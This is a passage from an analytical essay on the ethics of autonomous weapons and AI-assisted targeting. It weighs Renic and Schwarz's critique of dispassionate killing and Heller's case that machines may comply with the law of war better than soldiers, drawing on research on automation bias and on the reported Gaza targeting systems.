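People can feel less responsible without judging worse. In both the delivery-drone experiment and the Belgian pilot, the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the software gave good advice. The danger Kelman described arises when the instruction is wrong and nobody feels it is their place to object. Holbrook and colleagues gave participants bad advice but did not measure felt responsibility. None of these experiments divided a task among several people, so the claim about organisations remains untested.

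### Thought without feeling

According to Renic and Schwarz, perpetrators gradually become dehumanised as they work in a system that separates thinking from feeling. They argue that the absence of emotion, which defenders of autonomous weapons count as an advantage, is a loss, because a person without empathy or a sense of personal responsibility "cannot act as a human moral being". They also reject the proposal to solve this by training people to work better with the machine's logic, since that would make people even more like parts of the system.

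This is the least tested part of their account. The experiments measured choices, confidence and felt responsibility, and none followed soldiers long enough to see whether their empathy or their view of themselves changed. Rai and colleagues' research on dehumanisation concerned how people see their victims, so it provides little evidence about whether killing through a machine makes soldiers less able to act morally.

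Cappuccio and colleagues see the same distance from killing as a benefit because they expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers moral injury, even if the AI cannot solve complex ethical problems. Some evidence supports this. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan were 12–17%. But post-traumatic stress is not the same as moral injury, and drone crews also face much less danger, which could explain some of the difference.

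Distance does not reliably protect people from guilt, as Claude Eatherly's reaction to Hiroshima suggests. An engineer or commander might feel similar guilt about a weapon that killed the wrong people. The value of relief from guilt also depends on whether the attack was justified. If it was, sparing a soldier years of distress is a clear benefit, and Renic and Schwarz give no reason to deny it. If it was not, the distress might have led somebody to refuse the next order or report the attack.

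### Gospel and the human in the loop

The experiments with robots and cadets resemble decision-support systems more than autonomous weapons, because a person receives advice and then decides. In December 2023, Renic and Schwarz extended their argument to such a system in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. The Israeli magazine *+972* had just reported that Israel's military was using software called Gospel in Gaza to generate bombing targets much faster than before. Proponents of such systems say they make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Human operators, lawyers and others still decided whether to attack the suggested targets, but Renic and Schwarz called the comfort some people take from this "misplaced".

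Renic and Schwarz want a commitment to decency and restraint, which they argue the mere presence of a human being does not guarantee. Operators are unlikely to know what data the system has used, how its makers measure success, or how the latest update has changed its accuracy. Under time pressure, people also tend to prefer action to inaction, and a system valued mainly for how fast it produces targets leaves them little time to examine each one.

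A rule requiring human approval is therefore too weak. Approval protects people only if the person giving it can learn something about the target beyond the software's recommendation, has time to consider it, and is free to refuse.

Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* draws on Yuval Abraham's reporting about a second Israeli system, Lavender, which marked people for attack. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source called the staff a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify targets independently.

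If Abraham's sources are right, the machine's apparent superiority explains only part of what happened. Senior officers had told subordinates that they could rely on the lists, which is authorisation in Kelman's original sense. The officers could have demanded longer checks. Renic and Schwarz write that Israel had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. They argue that correcting this disregard for restraint would not remove the dangers of a system built for speed and scale. They may be right, but we cannot tell from Gaza how much harm the software would have done under stricter orders.

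The same question came up in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to allow its language models in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar replied in April that this limit seems to treat human authorisation as the main safeguard. Villar separates software that displays information, which people can still weigh for themselves, from software that produces finished targets. Software of the second kind has already chosen which features count, and these may not be the ones that matter in law. For example, a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while taking part, so an operator needs to know what the person is doing now.

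Villar's argument is legal and includes no evidence about how operators behave. But it offers a more precise test than whether a human is present, and it leaves more room for acceptable software than Renic and Schwarz do. They think AI targeting systems, tied to speed and scale, will "forever make difficult" the exercise of restraint.

### Weapons without an operator

An autonomous weapon with no human supervisor makes no recommendation for anybody to accept or reject, so automation bias cannot arise at the moment of attack. The experiments may be relevant to a supervisor who can still call off an attack, but without one, human judgement is absent at that moment. Renic and Schwarz can object to that absence without any psychology, as they do when they write that the weapons lack the very capacity to meet moral standards. But the evidence about human deference does not support this objection,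 and a defender could even use that evidence to argue that little is lost by removing an operator who approves almost everything.

Kelman's processes would instead have to affect the commanders who launch the weapons and the people who design them. A commander might come to trust a weapon because earlier launches went well, and launching it might become as easy as drone strikes became in Obama's account. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested people in that position. A commander planning a launch may also have hours to decide and a legal adviser to consult, so results from people making quick decisions at a screen may not apply.

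Güneysu suggests that one harm is moral deskilling, the loss of ethical judgement through lack of practice. This harm does not depend on an operator at the moment of attack. The idea comes from Harry Braverman's work in the 1970s on how automation devalued factory workers' skills, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor later applied it to soldiers. Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire virtues by repeatedly exercising them. If machines make the decisions that used to call for restraint, experienced soldiers get out of practice at showing it and recruits never learn to exercise it.

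Nigel Biggar objects that soldiers would become "differently skilled" rather than deskilled, and Guha and Galliott call Vallor's prediction of deskilling speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and expects the same in armies. The civilian evidence makes the prediction reasonable but doesn't confirm it for soldiers.

Güneysu also claims to see early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers ridiculed the dead and filmed demolitions for entertainment. This is weak support because the soldiers' conduct was gleeful and personal, the opposite of dispassionate killing, and there is no evidence that they had lost their judgement through using targeting software. Güneysu concedes that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI.

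Güneysu takes the comparison with Nazi Germany much further than Renic and Schwarz, who deny any moral equivalence. Güneysu writes that Kelman's approach can show how killing with these weapons "is not different from" the murders committed by the Nazi bureaucracy, pointing to the same calm planning and reduction of the dead to numbers. But Kelman's processes explain how people come to take part in violence they would otherwise resist, and acts that involve these processes can still differ in how wrong they are. The Nazi bureaucracy set out to exterminate whole peoples, while an army could use an autonomous weapon against a warship without any such aim.

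## Heller's objection: what if machines killed fewer civilians?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks it would be very hard to justify forbidding an autonomous weapon if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would have killed in the same fight. Heller, who worked at the same Copenhagen research centre as Renic, made this argument in an article published two weeks after "Crimes of Dispassion".

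Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, uses psychological research to support the familiar complaint that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers in combat rely on fast, intuitive thinking that is prone to bias. Exhaustion, noise and fear make their judgement worse. Heller blames these limits for much of the unlawful and mistaken killing in war. The article cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion cannot prevent such deaths, because the soldier does not know that the victim is a civilian.

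Heller concludes that a state may use an autonomous weapon wherever the weapon complies with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers do. If the weapon complies better, the state might have to use it, since the law requires constant care to spare civilians.

Heller wants people to choose a lawful target or type of target beforehand and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Heller calls this "meaningful human certification", a term from M. L. Cummings, and prefers it to having a person supervise each attack, because that person would be as hurried and fallible as a soldier. Heller expects people to make better decisions "in the cooler moments before combat begins".

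But Renic and Schwarz think cold violence starts in cooler moments. Robert McNamara's staff had time and data and were not under fire, yet they still made the body count their measure of success in Vietnam. Certification may remove errors caused by panic, but every weapon with the same settings will still repeat any errors of policy. Heller could answer that lawyers can examine a target profile before anybody uses it, which they cannot do with a frightened soldier's split-second choice. That is an advantage if the lawyers have the power to reject the profile.

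The same difficulty affects Heller's suggestion that programmers could prevent a weapon from attacking anyone it identifies as a civilian, even under orders. This would thwart a vengeful soldier or a criminal officer, but it would do less against a government that controls the programming. In the worst cases Renic and Schwarz describe, those in power set the policy.

### What the law requires a soldier to see

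Many critics say that obeying the law of war requires understanding other people's intentions. Heller replies that the law mostly relies on what an attacker can see. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets even when asleep. They become protected when they surrender by a recognised sign, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag. A soldier who wants to give up but shows no sign of it remains a target. Heller therefore treats recognising surrender as a task of classifying objects and behaviour, which machines may come to do well.

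Civilians who join the fighting are harder to identify. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks a machine could do as well as a person if the guns are recognisably toys. He concedes that a soldier would better understand the mother's fear and the children's game if the guns look real and nothing she shouts makes the situation clear. Heller also accepts that machines will struggle to judge the military advantage of an attack, as proportionality requires.

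These concessions apply to much of the counterterrorism and urban fighting that most worries Renic and Schwarz. Heller's legal argument works best when the targets are uniformed soldiers or warships.

### A real soldier and an ideal machine

The Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium* (May 2025) contains two replies to the article and a rejoinder by Heller. In one reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic say they share Heller's aim of restraining war. They accept that soldiers are flawed, and say they know of no critic whose case depends on people in war being mostly good. They object that Heller compares these flawed soldiers with an ideal machine. Heller describes the critics' imaginary soldier as one who perceives accurately and reasons without emotion, and they say this description fits the weapon he imagines.

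They also examine two of Heller's accuracy figures. Heller had cited a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies, which sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, to show that machines could recognise uniforms. Heller had also cited PatScan, a product said to identify some weapons with nearly 95% certainty, to show that they could recognise guns. Schwarz and Renic trace the PatScan figure to a promotional video for a system that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure measures how software would perform amid smoke and camouflage, against people trying to deceive it.

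Schwarz and Renic are less persuasive when they accuse Heller of analysing war "solely as an engineering problem". They object that his article lists human biases and the difficulty of correcting them as if soldiers were faulty equipment. But Heller was reporting what psychologists have found, and accepting that tired people make mistakes does not commit him to seeing war as an engineering problem. Their better objection is that his approach favours what researchers can count over soldiers' knowledge of a particular place and situation.

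Heller's confidence varied within the 2023 article. In the abstract, he writes that it is "only a matter of time" before the weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. In the conclusion, he first says that this is hard to rule out, then a page later calls it "highly likely". Schwarz and Renic's evidence weakens the more confident claims but barely affects the cautious one.

In the rejoinder *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller concedes that companies exaggerate and that states must not leave legal review to them. But for Heller the test is "strictly relational", meaning that a weapon must do at least as well as soldiers in a particular combat situation. Heller expects machines to pass it fairly soon in some fighting in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. The state that wants to use the weapon bears the burden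 of proof.

Schwarz and Renic also objected that developers train these systems on limited or unsuitable data. Heller answers that armies have the same problem when they train people, because no exercise can give recruits a realistic fear of death. A machine's training doesn't have to simulate fear, and the machine can practise in far more situations. This shows that human training has gaps too, but not which gaps cause more deaths.

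### Heller's dilemma

Heller then asks whether the critics reject the comparison between soldiers and machines altogether or only expect machines to do worse. If they reject it, they must oppose autonomous weapons even when the weapons would save civilians, a position Heller finds ethically unacceptable. If they only doubt the machines' performance, good enough evidence should change their minds. Heller finds both positions in Schwarz and Renic's reply, and both are also in "Crimes of Dispassion".

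Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to weaken the restraints on force and to "expand modes of killing rather than fostering restraint". Their objection from dignity rests on a separate claim, that a machine cannot weigh the moral worth of the person it attacks, and a lower civilian death toll would not answer that claim.

Heller's point about visible categories does not refute this claim either. A sleeping conscript in uniform is a lawful target, but whether that person morally deserves to die is a separate question that no machine can consider. Heller replies that soldiers rarely act on the answer and that mercy can get people killed. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now reveal where their trenches were.

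Anyone who treats the claim about capacity as absolute must accept civilian deaths that a machine would have prevented. But the claim need not be absolute. Heller cites Duncan Purves and colleagues, who think machines cannot act for the right moral reasons, yet allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh this. Someone with this view could still reject the weapons if using them would save only a handful of people. Renic and Schwarz do not say how many lives saved, if any, would be enough.

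Heller's evidence about fear and fatigue does not refute the prediction, which concerns what organisations do with a weapon over months or years. Calm officials can still loosen the targeting rules. But Renic and Schwarz would have to give up the prediction if armed forces adopted autonomous weapons, kept their targeting rules strict and killed fewer civilians over whole campaigns.

So Heller is wrong that the critics' position cannot be falsified, at least as far as their prediction goes. Schwarz and Renic call it an "open question" whether some technical problems will prove soluble. The charge fits the claim about capacity better because that is a moral claim, but no experiment could falsify Heller's view that preventing civilian deaths matters more either. Heller's forecast that machines will "one day" do better is also hard to falsify because it gives no date, though the test for particular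 combat situations avoids this problem.

### Accuracy per strike and total harm

Renic and Schwarz could grant Heller that the machine is more accurate and still reply that accuracy per strike is the wrong measure if easier targeting leads to many more strikes. They come close to this argument when they describe Project Maven, an American targeting program in which people still approve the targets. They cite a report that its users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

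Suppose, as an invented example, that an army using its old methods carries out 100 strikes, 10% of which wrongly hit civilians. With autonomous weapons, it halves the error rate but carries out 1,000 strikes, so the number that wrongly hit civilians rises from 10 to 50.

| | Strikes | Share that hit civilians | Strikes that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
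| Old methods against all 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Suppose an army replaces a weapon that wrongly hits civilians in 10% of strikes with one that does so in 5%, but increases its strikes from 100 to 1,000. Wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 50. At the new error rate, more than 200 strikes would produce more wrongful strikes than before. The law of proportionality would not necessarily prohibit this increase, because it applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the number of attacks.

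But the number of strikes is a policy choice. A government could buy the more accurate weapon and still permit only 100 strikes, and the expected number of wrongful ones would fall to five. The weapons add 40 wrongful strikes if the army would otherwise have left the other 900 targets alone, but prevent 50 if it would have attacked them all by the old methods, as in the last row. Extra strikes might also shorten the war or replace an artillery bombardment that would have killed more people.

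Renic and Schwarz can respond that the ease of killing affects the policy choice. The body count in Vietnam and Barack Obama's experience with drone strikes suggest this, although Obama did impose reforms. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason to expect harm from armies that prize speed and volume, but a poor objection to a weapon that a state uses under a strict limit.

Heller also considers the argument that more humane weapons could lead to more wars, because a democracy's voters accept war more easily when it spares their own soldiers and foreign civilians. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but notes that it also counts against most weapons that states have developed over the past century. Precision missiles, for example, also made strikes easier to accept. But somebody usually still had to find and approve each target, and the time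 this took limited the number of strikes. Autonomous weapons can remove that limit.

Heller's principles favour counting total harm. Heller wants war to cause as few civilian casualties as possible and treats obedience to the law as the best available way to achieve this, while admitting that this assumption is "not self-evident". To meet Heller's burden of proof by this measure, a state would need to estimate how many strikes it would carry out with and without the weapon, and the error rate in each case.

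### Comparing armies rather than machines

Marta Bo, an international lawyer, doubts that anyone can separate human accuracy from machine accuracy in this way. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that many states prefer to combine people and AI, so the relevant comparison is between different ways of combining them. In such a system, one person chooses what counts as suspicious, others label the data, software proposes a target and an officer approves it. Some targeting systems treat frequent changes of phone number as one sign that someone is a combatant. If that assumption leads to a civilian's death, it makes little sense to call the mistake purely human or purely mechanical.

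Heller answers that some states, including Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. Heller thinks only evidence can show whether software improves the decisions of people who work with it. Automation bias does harm when the software's recommendation is wrong, but when the recommendation is right, the danger is that a person will distrust it. Heller therefore wants humans in the loop only if the weapon is untrustworthy.

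This answers part of Bo's objection, since researchers could compare a unit that has the software with one that does not. But a weapon's reliability may vary from one street to the next, and the people using it may not know whether it is reliable where they are.

Bo also asks how a state could show that a machine makes fewer errors when statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller points to laboratory studies and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But marksmanship records show how often soldiers hit what they aim at, not how often they aim at the wrong person. The 70% figure is also inadequate, because it measures the share of civilian deaths that came from misidentification, and the comparison requires the share of decisions to fire that were mistaken. Because Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, the lack of a human error rate counts against using the weapons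 until someone supplies one.

Heller and Bo also disagree about blame. Heller argues that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists because no court can convict a soldier of a war crime for an honest mistake. Bo replies that the existing gap results partly from how states write and enforce the law, so they should narrow it instead of using it as the standard for new weapons. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. After some aviation accidents, people blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

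Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) question Heller's standard from another direction in *Programmed to Obey*. They suggest that machines that comply strictly with humanitarian law could still be incompatible with its humanitarian ethos. This is close to the claim about capacity, because the law permits many killings that a person might choose not to carry out.

In 2026, Güneysu agreed with Heller that human supervision of these weapons will often come too late to matter, but saw this as a reason to distrust the weapons rather than to remove the supervisor. Güneysu mainly fears that soldiers will slowly lose their moral skills, which would also create a problem for a relational test. If soldiers who rely on machines become worse at telling civilians from combatants, the machines won't have to perform as well to match them. A state could prevent this by measuring soldiers' performance before it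 introduces the weapons and holding the machines to that standard.
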